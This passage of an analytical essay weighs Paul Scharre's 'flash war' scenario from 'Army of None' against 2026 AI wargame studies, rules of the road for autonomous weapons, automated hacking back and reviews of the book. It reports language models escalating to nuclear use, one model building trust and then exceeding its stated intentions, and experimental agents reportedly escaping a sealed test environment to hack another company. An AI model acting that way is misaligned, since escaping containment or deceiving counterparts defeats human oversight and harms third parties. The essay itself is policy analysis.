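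Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a flash war, because machines respond to machines and a false signal looks like a real attack. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Three times a model reached all-out nuclear war, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe but still extreme step that an accident then escalated. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its own level of escalation only a quarter of the time. As with the booksellers' pricing bots, the outcome depended on which programs met. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn.

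Payne's games provide little evidence about speed. Both sides moved once per turn, however long they took, and no person was trying to intervene. GPT-5.2 did become far more aggressive in scenarios with a deadline, which resembles Schelling's premium on haste, but Payne notes that those scenarios also differed in other ways.

Tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95% of Payne's games, and much of that may come from the set-up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models as single multiple-choice questions, with no opponent. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 1.9% of its answers on escalation. The larger number of choices in a game explains only part of the difference. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices between the two sides, and a 1.9% chance at each would produce nuclear use in roughly 45% of games.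 Interaction could explain the rest, and so could the roles and deadlines in Payne's scenarios. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players, and say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows the source. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that the escalation in open-ended wargames can come from the language model acting as umpire, and argues that no such game should inform policy without an auditable safety case.

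Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The language of a prompt can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. If a government relied on such a model, its rivals could not safely predict its next move from its last one.

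Scharre's 2018 claim in chapter 18 that AI could not imagine another person's intent is now dated. Payne's models did this routinely. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next move missed by an average of 85 points on a scale of up to 1,000, and the models' descriptions of one another largely matched how they played. The models still made serious mistakes. In one game, Claude mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, and GPT-5.2 then issued a strategic nuclear threat and won.

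These are language models from 2025 playing heads of state, and the software in a patrol drone may have no comparable ability. The results also weaken the connection Scharre draws between understanding an opponent and showing restraint. He praises President Kennedy for seeing that Khrushchev needed a way to back down without humiliation. Claude also understood its opponents well, but it used that understanding to build trust when the stakes were low and then exceed its stated intentions once they were nuclear.

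### Rules of the road

In chapter 21, Scharre considers four ways that states might limit autonomous weapons. They could ban fully autonomous weapons, ban only those that target people, agree on rules of the road, or adopt a general principle about human judgement in war. He expects a full ban to fail, because a software patch could make a supervised drone fully autonomous and rivals couldn't check whether this had happened. A ban on weapons that target people looks more achievable to him, but it would protect civilians without making crises safer. A principle about human judgement would provide a standard for assessing future weapons, but it wouldn't provide rules for what two armed drones should do when they meet.

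Scharre's proposed rules of the road would be a non-binding code for autonomous military systems. He suggests two rules: an armed robot should shoot only if someone has shot at it first, and its response must be "limited, discriminating, and proportionate". He argues that in a crisis, governments that want to avoid war would follow the rules out of self-interest, since each gains if the other's machines are predictable. The first rule also partly enforces itself, because anyone who shoots at a robot can expect it to shoot back. Scharre expects the rules to collapse once a war has begun, as earlier rules on submarine warfare did, because neither side is then trying to avoid war. He accepts this because the rules are meant to prevent the war from starting.

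A rule of shooting second suits robots better than crewed ships, because a navy can accept losing a robot. The rule is weakest where the first salvo could destroy a whole swarm. It also offers little protection in computer networks, where it may be unclear what counts as being fired upon or who fired.

If a Chinese drone mistakes sun glint for fire from a Japanese drone, both may end up shooting, even though each followed the first rule based on the data it had. Whether the fighting escalates then depends on the second rule. If each reply exactly matches the fire received, the exchange continues at a steady level until one side runs out of ammunition. If each side overestimates the incoming fire by 10%, every full round is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times as intense as the one before, and after ten rounds the fighting is almost seven times as heavy. The exchange dies out by itself only if replies are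 smaller than the attacks they answer. A limit of one salvo followed by withdrawal would also end it, but Scharre does not say how strict "limited" should be.

In an interview with the Harvard International Review after the book came out, Scharre offered the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a possible model. He thought an easier first step would be for Russia and China to say publicly that people would always control nuclear launches, and complained that neither had done so. Both have since done so in some form. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made such a commitment, all except Israel and North Korea, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) gave the same count on 3 December 2026. Those commitments do not cover how armed drones or ships should behave when they meet on patrol. The major powers appear to have no public agreement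 on that, and Scharre's rules of the road remain a proposal.

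## How likely a flash war is: the interviews, Scharre's answer and the reviews

The people Scharre interviewed disagreed about whether a flash war could happen. Heather Roff thought the worry was valid, mainly for networks of linked systems like those in her India and Pakistan example. Bradford Tousley of DARPA liked the comparison with automated trading but did not expect a flash war. At the end of chapter 13, he told Scharre he doubted that large military effects would happen in milliseconds, because weapons have to travel. He said even a hypersonic weapon might need 20 minutes to fly 700 miles. He made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving radars and radios.

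Tousley's figures are generous. A weapon counts as hypersonic above about five times the speed of sound, and at that speed 700 miles takes roughly 12 minutes. That still leaves time to phone someone, so the correction changes little. Distance matters more, because rival patrols may be within sight of each other. A missile flying a kilometre a second reaches a ship ten kilometres away in ten seconds.

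Flight time also slows the fighting only if each side waits for a missile to land before it replies. If both sides' software answered each launch five seconds after detecting it, they could together order 240 launches during the first missile's 20-minute flight, provided they had enough missiles. Leaders would have time to learn what was happening, but the missiles would already be in the air. Tousley's objection works well against the idea of a war that engulfs a region in seconds, but less well against a local clash or software that reacts to launches.

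Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence and two levels above Tousley, relied on people to stop a runaway process. He told Scharre that the Pentagon always emphasised teams of people and machines with the human in front, and called this "the ultimate circuit breaker". If a swarm of robots started behaving unexpectedly, its operators "would just shut it down". But he would also let a machine decide to launch some cyber counterattacks. He compared this to Aegis, arguing that in missile defence, electronic warfare and cyberwarfare everyone coming at you is an enemy. Tousley wanted autonomy in cyberspace for defence only.

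Work described how a counterattack might go wrong. A machine responding to a cyberattack disables a control system that turns out to be running an airplane, and the airplane crashes although nobody decided to shoot it down. Work was confident that scientists, ethicists and lawyers could help design enough checks to manage the risk. But his example shows a problem with the Aegis comparison. A missile heading for a ship is a threat whoever fired it, but a cyberattack may come through a bystander's hijacked computer. A person also can't act as a circuit breaker if they learn of the counterattack only after the crash.

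### Automated hacking back

An organisation under attack may hack back, breaking into the attacker's computers to find out who is responsible or to shut them down. People can make each decision, even when software helps carry it out. When the FBI took down Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, it redirected the infected machines to friendly servers, which automatically sent them a command to stop. Scharre considers that far different from letting the software decide.

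There was already pressure to automate cyber defense. In 2015 Keith Alexander, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, told a Senate committee that the Pentagon had 15,000 separate networks to defend and that fixing their flaws by hand took months. "The humans should be out of the loop," he said. He was talking about repairs to the Pentagon's own networks, which are unlikely to provoke another country, whereas a counterattack would enter someone else's networks.

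A signal can cross a network in milliseconds, but a damaging attack can take far longer to prepare or carry out. Scharre writes that Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and came to light in 2010, had clearly taken a professional team months or years to design. The attacks that shut down Estonian banks and cash machines in 2007 by flooding them with traffic lasted two weeks. A flash cyberwar would therefore need attacks that both sides had prepared beforehand, or software that could find its own way into an unfamiliar network.

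Software of that kind was immature when the book came out. David Brumley rated Mayhem, his contest-winning program, as roughly equal to a competent security professional just out of college. Such software is much less hypothetical now. In July 2026 two experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, as Rebecca Gordon recounts in the column *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026). The incident is evidence about automated attack but offers little evidence about retaliation, because the target was a company and not a state.

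Scharre found the problem most plausible with cyberweapons, but the Pentagon policy he helped to write exempted them. He explains in chapter 14 that he and the other drafters considered cyberweapons important but expected to achieve nothing at all if they tried to include them.

### Scharre's answer for each domain

At the end of chapter 14, Scharre writes that a physical war that spirals out of control "in mere seconds seems unlikely", because missiles and undersea robots can move only so fast. Accidents with autonomous weapons would probably unfold over minutes and hours, so people could see what was happening and at least try to limit the effects. But he thinks a flash cyberwar "is a real possibility", because automated hacking back could cause escalation between nations almost instantly, and human oversight would then give only an illusion of safety.

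His view rules out a physical war in seconds, but a clash lasting ten minutes could still do harm that no government can undo. The other side may not believe that the clash was an accident, or may have lost too many people to care. Scharre finds it hard to imagine that the United States would have stayed out of the war if Japan had blamed the attack on Pearl Harbor on one rogue admiral.

Pearl Harbor was an enormous attack, though, and the book's introduction describes a smaller one that did not lead to war. On 1 September 1983 the Soviet military shot down an airliner that had strayed into its airspace on the way from Alaska to Seoul, killing 269 people, including an American congressman. Even without starting a war, a deadly mistake like this can make both sides more likely to misread the next one. The Soviet Union feared retaliation and went on alert, and it was still on alert when Stanislav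 Petrov's screen showed five incoming missiles later that month.

Scharre also doubts that people could always use the extra minutes. Work's plan for a misbehaving swarm depends on a working off switch. Jamming or the original fault could stop the switch from working, and a software switch can also have bugs, interact with other programs in unexpected ways, or be hacked. An Aegis crew can cut the power by hand, but a drone has no crew aboard to do this.

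### What he said in 2025

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025 and published that December, Scharre still distinguished between physical war and cyberwar. He said a back-and-forth missile exchange might take several hours and a ground invasion at least days, because AI would not change how fast things fly. He thought large-scale war at machine speed might be 30 or 40 years away, but he expected automation to arrive much sooner in cyberspace, where a conflict could unfold in minutes.

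Scharre seemed less worried in the interview than in the book that a single incident would start a war. The book says that in a crisis "even the tiniest incident can trigger war" and gives the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 as an example. In the interview he said that history has no real examples of accidental wars, but many of miscalculation. He didn't think a collision between Chinese and American drones in the South China Sea would lead to full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse. He worried more about added friction, and about leaders who felt they had to respond to look strong.

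Scharre also emphasised a different cyber danger than before. Rodriguez asked him for a plausible scenario in which cyber capabilities shift the balance of power or trigger escalation between major states. He chose malware that could plan and adapt to the defences it met, and that might remain a threat after its makers' purpose had passed. He also suggested that defenders would be more cautious than attackers about using unpredictable AI, since a defensive system might, for example, lock an organisation's own staff out of its network. If he is right, that caution makes automated hacking back less likely, because defenders would have to switch it on.

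Scharre still wanted human circuit breakers, but of a different kind from Work's. He told 80,000 Hours that a system should have limits on how far it can go before a person must act for it to continue. A weapon built this way would stop when it lost contact, so it wouldn't need to receive a shutdown command. But an enemy could also stop it by jamming its communications, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons to build autonomous weapons.

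### The record by late 2026

As of early December 2026, no case of two sides' autonomous systems escalating against each other appears to be public. Autonomous weapons have reportedly killed people, however. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, apparently in mid-2024, that became public only in June 2026. Once in "Terminator mode", the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight.

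On 6 July 2026 Russia attacked Zaporizhzhia with drones that their operators could no longer control. According to Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, developers had trained the drones to target fuel canisters, and Russian forces had identified some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing them. This is an example of brittleness, but as with the Ukrainian test, no opposing machine took part in the reported events. Both attacks happened during a war, so they can't show whether a clash between patrols would start one.

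In the 2026 Iran war, AI mostly seems to have shortened the work that comes before a decision. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Cooper also said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. This arrangement is semiautonomous in Scharre's terms, although we can't tell from it how long anyone spent on each decision.

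*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026) still treats inadvertent escalation by autonomous systems as possible. Its scenario is a proxy war in which a machine misidentifies a target or attacks a great power's forces without authorisation. It rates this and related pressures as "somewhat likely" to raise the chance of a war between great powers. It also lists reasons for doubt, including cases in which Cold War leaders de-escalated under great pressure.

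The lack of a known flash war is only weak evidence that the danger is small. There is little sign that any two rivals have yet created the conditions for a physical one, and two governments might have had a brief automated exchange in cyberspace and kept it secret.

### How reviewers treated the scenario

Reviewers in 2018 praised *Army of None*, mostly for its range and clarity. They said much less about flash war, and none of the four reviews discussed here uses the term.

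The Economist's *When weapons can think for themselves*, from April 2018, comes closest to Scharre's cyber scenario. It accepts in one sentence that weapons able to activate themselves, for instance to answer a cyberattack, will pose "some risks of escalation", then turns to the benefits of combining such weapons with human control. It attributes the graver dangers to future systems with general intelligence, perhaps 20 years away. This nearly reverses Scharre's argument. He writes in chapter 15 that autonomous weapons are risky because narrow AI fails at tasks that need general intelligence, and the Harpy was already fully autonomous without it.

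In *War Machines*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, Stephanie Carvin (2018) predicts that the book will probably be the most important one on its subject for general readers for at least a decade. She does not discuss flash war. She discusses the theory that accidents are inevitable in fast, highly interactive systems, but applies it to complex systems in general, not to two rivals' systems setting each other off. She criticizes Scharre for his many film references and for neglecting alliances, and asks how allies' AI systems will work together if much of the technology is secret. The Patriot that shot down a British jet was missing identification codes, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

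Michael Klare (2018), a professor of peace and security studies, reviewed the book for *Arms Control Today*. He agrees that unintended escalation is a risk and says policymakers have paid it far too little attention, but he concentrates on nuclear weapons. He fears that governments will give machines more say over launches, and that AI-equipped drones will find the submarines and mobile launchers a country needs to retaliate. He doesn't mention the Flash Crash or cyberwar. In chapter 13, by contrast, Scharre calls nuclear command a niche application and argues that accidents could cause escalation even if people keep control of the nuclear trigger. In 2025 he called a disarming first strike of the kind Klare describes "super unlikely", but thought fear of one could still push a country to build more weapons or launch early.

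Nathaniel Lewis, an Air Force lieutenant writing in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, calls the book a must-read for anyone who works with autonomous systems. He covers the Patriot and Aegis chapters and the danger of friendly fire but does not discuss flash war. He also says that Scharre withholds his personal stance until the conclusion. That may be true of the debate over a ban, but Scharre gives his verdict on flash war in chapter 14.

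Nobody in this group disputes or examines the scenario. Carvin and Lewis leave it out, while The Economist and Klare accept a general risk of escalation without asking how fast it would happen or whether people could stop it. Their praise is evidence that Scharre explained autonomous weapons well, but it has little bearing on how likely a flash war is.

*Flash Wars*, a commentary Ulrike Franke wrote for the European Council on Foreign Relations in late 2018, took up the idea more directly. Franke explains flash crashes as chain reactions between automated systems and says that autonomous weapons could turn them into "flash wars". She doesn't mention Scharre or his book. She notes that operations could speed up even more in cyberspace, where no physical limits slow them down. This is close to Scharre's distinction between cyber and physical flash wars, but she treats it as a difference of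 degree and does not say that a physical flash war is unlikely.

Later accounts often dropped the distinction. The summary that Rodriguez published with the 2025 interview says Scharre warns of an era of "flash wars" that spiral out of control as quickly as a stock market crash, although in the interview he raised the idea as a question and stressed how long missiles take to fly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 survey by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, warns that accidents in automated warfare could spiral out of control before people can intervene. It makes this claim about autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare together, but its example of automatic retaliation comes from computer networks. MonsterMind, a National Security Agency project revealed by a leak in 2014, was to block cyberattacks automatically and might one day have struck back. The survey then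 moves from automatic retaliation to full-scale war, and Tousley's point about flight times applies to that step.
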